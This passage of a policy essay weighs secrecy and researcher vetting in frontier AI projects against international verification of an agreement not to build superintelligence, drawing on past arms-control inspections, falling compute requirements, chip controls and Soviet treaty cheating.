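Thiergart raises the better objection that security matters even if China has caught up. Once AI speeds up AI research, each side would have a strong incentive to sabotage the other, and a few lost weeks might be impossible to make up. A project that accepted leaks would therefore still have to vet people who can change the training data or code, but it would have less reason to vet people who can only read about the data or code.

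### What an agreement would have to monitor

An agreement not to build superintelligence would remove much of the reason for secrecy, but each country would need to check that the other was complying. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to endanger the country inspected.

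Katzke and Futerman expect this problem to defeat arms control for AI in general, because military and civilian systems look alike and both will be widespread. They are more hopeful about arms control for superintelligence, because they think it would stand out from most civilian AI and no economy depends on it yet. A country could also keep its large training clusters separate from the computers that run its military AI, so that inspectors would learn less.

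Past arms inspections mostly examined objects rather than people. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American inspectors lived beside a missile plant in Votkinsk, Russia, for 13 years, and Soviet and then Russian inspectors lived beside one in Magna, Utah. They checked what left the gates and did not need to know about the workers' debts or politics. Inspectors can also enter private American plants to check for chemical weapons, though the government generally needs a warrant if the owner refuses. Inspections of data centers could follow these examples and intrude on researchers far less than level 5 security would.

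This gets harder as techniques improve. If the computing power needed for a given result keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a training run that needs 27,000 chips today would need 1,000 in three years. Inspectors would have to visit smaller and smaller data centers, or the agreement would have to restrict the research itself, which would mean monitoring researchers, this time to find out whether they were secretly making progress. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests building controls into AI chips, which could postpone that choice but wouldn't help with chips already in use.

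### The danger of weak security

Arnold's support for more government secrecy deserves attention because he has written extensively about its harms. He argues that China could reach AGI first, on its own or through theft and sabotage, and use it to gain a monopoly on global power. He compares AI companies to private nuclear facilities and thinks transparency rules can't protect them from a hostile intelligence service. If he is right, the harm of closely watching a few thousand researchers is small compared with the danger.

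This is a strong argument against handling weights carelessly, especially once a stolen model can do AI research for the thief. But technical controls protect weights better than they protect ideas, so a project could take Arnold's warning seriously without reading its researchers' messages. He doesn't show that China couldn't soon find the same techniques itself, or that the intrusive measures that protect ideas would delay China more than they delayed the United States, and he would need to show both to justify those measures.

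The main objection to an agreement is that an authoritarian government would cheat. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret weapons program with tens of thousands of staff. Western governments learned how large the program was mainly from defectors, beginning with the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. Inspections would make cheating on AI harder, but the United States would still have to protect the models it already had, because a stolen one would give a cheating government a head start.
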